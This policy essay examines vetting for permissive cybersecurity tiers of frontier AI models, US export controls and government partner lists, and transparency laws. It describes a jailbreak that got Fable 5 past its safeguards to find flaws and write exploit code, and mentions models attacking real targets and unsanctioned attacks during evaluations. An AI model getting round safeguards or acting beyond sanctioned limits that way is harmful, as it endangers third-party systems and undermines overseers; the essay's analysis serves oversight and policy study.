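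Independent researchers can join Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Someone who works alone could register a business, but it would still need either outside recognition or at least two certified testers. A newcomer with no partner and no public record can get stuck, because the easiest way to earn a record is to find and prove serious flaws, and Red Team Access makes proving them easier. They can still prove a flaw without AI, as researchers did for decades, but they will be competing with people who have the model.

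There is a reasonable case for the rule. A lone applicant has no employer to run background checks, manage devices or notice strange behaviour, and Red Team Access removes almost all of the protection against attacks. But Anthropic is judging researchers by the institutions around them, and plenty of good security research comes from people who have none. (Applicants whom the rules exclude by nationality have no such remedy.)

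According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported in November that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's entry tier, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own results partly support them. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Blue access to Astra is therefore no use to anyone who needs to show that an attack works remotely, even though Astra is among the strongest models available.

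The complaint is weaker for other tasks. In August OpenAI tested how well its models could find flaws in a codebase and report them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue members can use, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly because the specialised model sometimes wrote less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. A Blue member therefore has a better model than an attacker with a free model for much defensive work, and for some exploit work in a test setting.

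Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did, but they then have to set up and run a second, weaker model for the tasks that Blue refuses. A large bank can do that in an afternoon, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may not have the hardware or the time.

OpenAI is responding to unmet demand mainly by moving users to less restricted access. Teams whose authorised work includes exploits can apply for Red, and Blue members are due to get fewer refusals from Astra. ENTER.CO reports that GPT-6 Cyber should reach the remaining Red customers within weeks, and that a $1 billion subsidy programme will help defence teams with few resources, including governments. The subsidy should help a town that cannot afford the model, but it won't help a researcher who does not qualify for access.

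Each time OpenAI answers a complaint by loosening a tier's restrictions or moving members to a higher tier, it also makes a leaked account more dangerous. Better classifiers would avoid this trade-off, but only for requests that are blocked by mistake.

Biologists remain the worst served professional group, and Fable still routes their work questions to a weaker model. An employed penetration tester can look up what evidence Anthropic asks for and expect a decision within weeks. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a virologist with equally good credentials could only wait for Anthropic to open enrolment.

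## Who decides who is trusted, and what can outsiders check?

Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll its first life scientists, and the two jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access, Anthropic's most permissive cybersecurity tier. For the lower tiers, Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria and decide who qualifies themselves. RUSI describes the resulting standards as fragmented and ad hoc.

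The US government's role grew quickly. At the start of May 2026, it was testing new models by agreement with their developers through CAISI, a centre in the Department of Commerce. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major US developer had signed up and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Those agreements covered what the models could do, but by the end of June officials were also involved in choosing the customers.

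### From a voluntary order to export controls

President Trump delayed a first version of an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he signed a slimmer version a few weeks later, on 2 June, that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order was meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order required agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability to identify "covered frontier models".

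A developer with such a model can volunteer to release it in three stages. The government gets the model first, for up to 30 days. A group of "trusted partners" gets it next, giving the operators of important systems time to fix them before the public gets the model. The developer and the government select the partners together, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed a much less selective restriction. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. (US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.) Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off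 access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government's concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

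Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reportedly all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

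Security experts mostly sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security firm, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration expressing concern.

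The government had grounds for worry. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws that criminals could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Within three days of the public release of a model in that class, officials heard that its safeguards had a weakness, and nobody could yet say how serious it was. A short pause while testers checked would have been a defensible precaution.

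But the directive was poorly matched to the danger of a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Mythos 5's approved customers also already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a flaw in Fable 5's classifiers did not make Mythos 5 any riskier. Restricting both models by nationality makes more sense if officials wanted to limit the capability itself to Americans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls also suggests this motive. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", a trade-law term for goods reaching people or places they were not meant for.

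On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who its users were.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Yet by September, with Fable 5.1, the default tier allowed the behaviour that had set off export controls in June, except for the exploit code. That month Anthropic also promised programmers a 60% fall in interventions, though part of that fall may only have undone the new classifier's extra blocking.

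The episode also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this could stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency, though it would be used to assess the models of the companies writing it.

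### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go first to about 20 customers, none of whom it named. The Associated Press described them as approved by the administration. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes a softer statement from OpenAI, that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Outsiders could not tell whether officials could refuse a customer or could only complain after being told of one.

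OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It also acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. That is a reason for some kind of gradual release, but not for the government to pick the customers. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to a few people controlling such a technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

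The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, until its public release on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). Officials were involved in choosing customers for longer than that.

### The trusted-partner list

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak required government approval. The White House had also announced a new programme, Gold Eagle, as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities with private companies. One of CNBC's sources expected the programme to make the White House the place where these access decisions are made.

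A White House official denied this. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a Romanian report, the official said that the administration does not approve releases, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release a model. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Anthropic had just lost two models for 18 days and any developer would have had reason to treat a polite request about its customers as an instruction. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

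Under the administration's framework, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The administration finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did not publish the text, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) gives two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

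The second defence is weak, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them. The first justifies hiding the test questions, since a foreign developer could learn from them what US officials consider dangerous. But it does little to explain why a water company cannot find out whether it is allowed to apply.

Secrecy also helps the companies that have already seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed it. A large developer can ask an official what would satisfy the rules, while a small one has to guess. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

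It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early December, officials met several large AI companies to set dates for a separate safety accord. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover auditors, boards and internal controls, but not who becomes a trusted partner.

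The selection of trusted partners compares badly with the developers' own programmes. A small testing firm can read Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access and reapply if Anthropic turns it down, but a firm that wants to be a trusted partner has no published standard to meet and no known way to appeal.

### Consequences abroad

After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic offered the bloc's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access it would have, and the American controls in June complicated the talks. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

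By then Mythos 5.1 was out, and a European Commission spokesperson said ENISA would not get it. According to one unnamed source, the UK's AISI did not get it either, though it had been one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its nationality rule two months earlier, but an organisation's location evidently still affected whether it could get the newest model.

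A few weeks' delay matters more for an evaluator than for most customers. Europeans could use Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.1. Because of the delay, European officials had to judge the risks of a model on sale in their own countries partly from tests of its predecessor.

Other governments drew conclusions about relying on American suppliers. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A commentary from Brookings, a US think tank, argued that Washington should work through the international network of AI safety institutes instead of surprising its allies. The State Department saw no contradiction between protecting critical technology and promoting American AI abroad,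 which may be true for countries confident of staying on the approved list.

### Why evaluators need the permissive version

An evaluator wants to know how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and how hard it is to make them fail. Testing the public version helps show how hard the safeguards are to break, but it can mislead the evaluator about how much harm the model could do without them.

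Someone who saw only that Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack evaluations could conclude that the model was bad at hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An evaluator who knows this can judge how useful a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be to a criminal, and therefore how strong its safeguards need to be.

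According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, CAISI gets models with reduced or disabled safeguards for this reason. AISI would also have learned much less about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks if a classifier had ended each run at the first suspicious command.

Which version an evaluator should test depends on how the developer built the tier. If the developer only relaxed a classifier, the evaluator can test the model with classifiers off to learn the worst that members of any tier could do with it. To check what a particular tier still blocks, such as ransomware under Red Team Access, the evaluator also needs that tier's settings. A separately trained model, such as GPT-6 Cyber or Claude Gov, needs its own tests, because training may have changed what the model can do as well as what it refuses. If only the contract differs, the evaluator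 has to read it.

Evaluators' access is itself a permissive tier and carries the risks of one. In AISI's July tests, models attacked real targets, which showed that a trustworthy tester can still cause an accident. Evaluators can also lose their independence. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June controls, and it has no permanent basis in law. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was pushed out as its director after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. A developer or foreign government might reasonably want a second opinion from a body the administration does not control.

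### What is public about four permissive tiers

The table compares how much outsiders can learn about four permissive versions. "Not found" means the information was not in the developers' announcements or the press coverage of them. A system card or a later post could contain it.

| | Mythos, for cybersecurity | GPT-6 Cyber | Anthropic's life-science tier | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card or test results | Published for Mythos 5 | Partial: scores on several tests | Partial: types of classifier and some results | Not found: claim of rigorous testing, no scores |
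| Admission criteria | Published for the two lower tiers, partial for Specialized Access | Partial: Daybreak Red plus a separate approval | Partial: approved professionals, initially in US organisations | Partial: US agencies working in classified environments |
| Number admitted | Partial: about 200 organisations by June | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Refusals and revocations | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
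| Misuse found | Partial: one leak, first reported by the press | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Outside testing | Partial: AISI and CAISI, with limited results | Not found | Partial: protein designs, but not safeguards | Partial: government and cloud companies, results not public |

Developers publish more about the models than about the people using them. For Mythos, outsiders can read the entry requirements and a good deal about the model's abilities, but they can't find out how many applicants Anthropic rejected, how many members it later removed, or why.

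The empty row on refusals and revocations is the easiest to fill. OpenAI withdrew some Daybreak Blue accounts after its verification fault and told the people affected, so it must know how many there were. Both companies have to track approvals to run their programmes. Publishing the totals would take little work, though the numbers might be embarrassing.

The misuse row is harder to interpret. No reported misuse could mean that there was none, that the developer missed it, or that the developer did not disclose it. In the one public case, the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview, the public learned of it from journalists. A published annual count would at least show whether the developer knew of misuse it had not otherwise reported.

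Claude Gov is the least transparent of the four. Anthropic announced it without test results and cannot count misuse by the Department of War because it can't see the department's prompts.

GPT-6 Cyber was only weeks old at the start of December, so some of its gaps may close. The life-science tier had been admitting members for about three months by then, so newness is a weaker explanation for its gaps.

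### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

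Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, even if the general public can't access it. On a plain reading, Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos 5 when the first Glasswing partner began working with it, and the same applies to OpenAI and GPT-6 Cyber. The Act exempts access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so lending AISI a copy for testing doesn't count as deployment.

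It is less clear whether a developer owes a new report for a tier that changes only the classifiers. The developer could argue that it doesn't, because the model itself is unchanged. If that argument is right, Anthropic could open a more permissive tier of a model it has already reported on without publishing anything further under this rule. The phrase "generally applicable" leaves another gap, because it seems to exclude terms negotiated with a single customer. People who think tiers let developers loosen safeguards out of public view worry about concessions of this kind.

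Claude Gov also seems to meet the definition of a deployed model, since a government department is a third party and uses it for real work. But a developer may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must describe and explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A report on a new government version could therefore comply with the Act but reveal very little.

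None of this requires developers to publish how many customers they approve or reject, or how many accounts they close. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition is narrow. Unauthorised access, for example, counts only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury. The Discord group only used the model through somebody else's access and hurt nobody, so the incident would not have qualified as unauthorised access.

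New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the act defines deployment by whether third parties can use the model, makes an exception for evaluation, and allows redactions. It should therefore treat restricted and government versions much as SB 53 does. Neither law requires figures on vetting.

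The EU's AI Act covers models placed on the EU market, meaning those supplied for distribution or use there in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. A restricted model can therefore fall under the Act even if it has only a handful of customers. If a European bank used Mythos 5 to defend its network, for example, Anthropic would have placed the model on the EU market. The Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Most of the resulting documents go to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may know a good deal about a permissive tier that the public doesn't.

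The AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, if an army and a police force used the same system, the Act would still cover the policing. The exclusion also refers to systems, while the duties for general-purpose AI fall on the developers of models, so building a defence product on a public model does not obviously exempt the model. Anthropic built Claude Gov only for US national security customers, and as long as it does not supply Claude Gov in the EU, the Act would not apply to it even without the exclusion.

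All three laws can therefore cover a permissive tier, but they mainly require information about models and their risks and largely don't address whether the right people have access.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Some of the information that developers and governments withhold would help attackers, including warning signs that only work while they are secret. For example, a reviewer might look at any account that sends more than 50 suspicious requests a day. If the developer published that threshold, an attacker could avoid review by sending 49.

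Good entry criteria still work after they are published. An attacker who knows that Anthropic accepts a recognised accreditation still has to earn or forge one, and forging it is risky because Anthropic checks with the issuer where it can. If a criterion stops working once applicants can read it, it was probably too easy to fake. Anthropic's published list for Red Team Access suggests that developers can describe most of their vetting without helping attackers much.

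The identities of members deserve more protection, because a public list of organisations with Specialized Access would show targets to anyone who wanted to steal that access. Publishing only totals avoids most of this danger, and still lets outsiders see whether the developer ever refuses anybody and how the numbers change as the programme grows. For example, a developer could report that it had received 1,000 applications, approved 700, and later removed 40 of those members, six of them for misuse (these numbers are invented). In a programme with 20 customers, even a total might identify somebody, so the developer could publish it a year late or give a range.

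Under SB 53, California must publish anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents every year from 2027. Requiring the same for approvals and revocations of access would be a modest change.

The developer's totals don't show outsiders whether each approved member should have been approved. An independent auditor could check this. If the auditor checked 60 approvals at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 approvals, again with no mistakes. For a tier with 200 organisations, the auditor could check them all and publish the result without naming any of them. The auditor would have to examine login records and alerts as well as application files, because leaked accounts can let in more malicious people than bad approvals do.

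Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to something partly similar. Under the accord companies signed at the White House in September, outside auditors check whether internal controls and detection systems work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports. The companies agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of the year and aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant mainly to catch models that hack into systems or otherwise behave in unintended ways. Auditors could also check customer vetting, but the published terms don't require it.

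Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Each company also hires its own auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. The agency can get answers that a company would rather not give, but the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it would probably examine vetting only if a developer had misled people about it.

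For classified work, an auditor with full access to Anthropic's files would have little to examine, because the government holds the records of how the Department of War used Claude Gov. Checking whether officials kept to the contract's two bans would take someone outside the chain of command with a security clearance and the right to see those records, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. They could tell the public that they had checked and whether they found a breach, while keeping the details secret.
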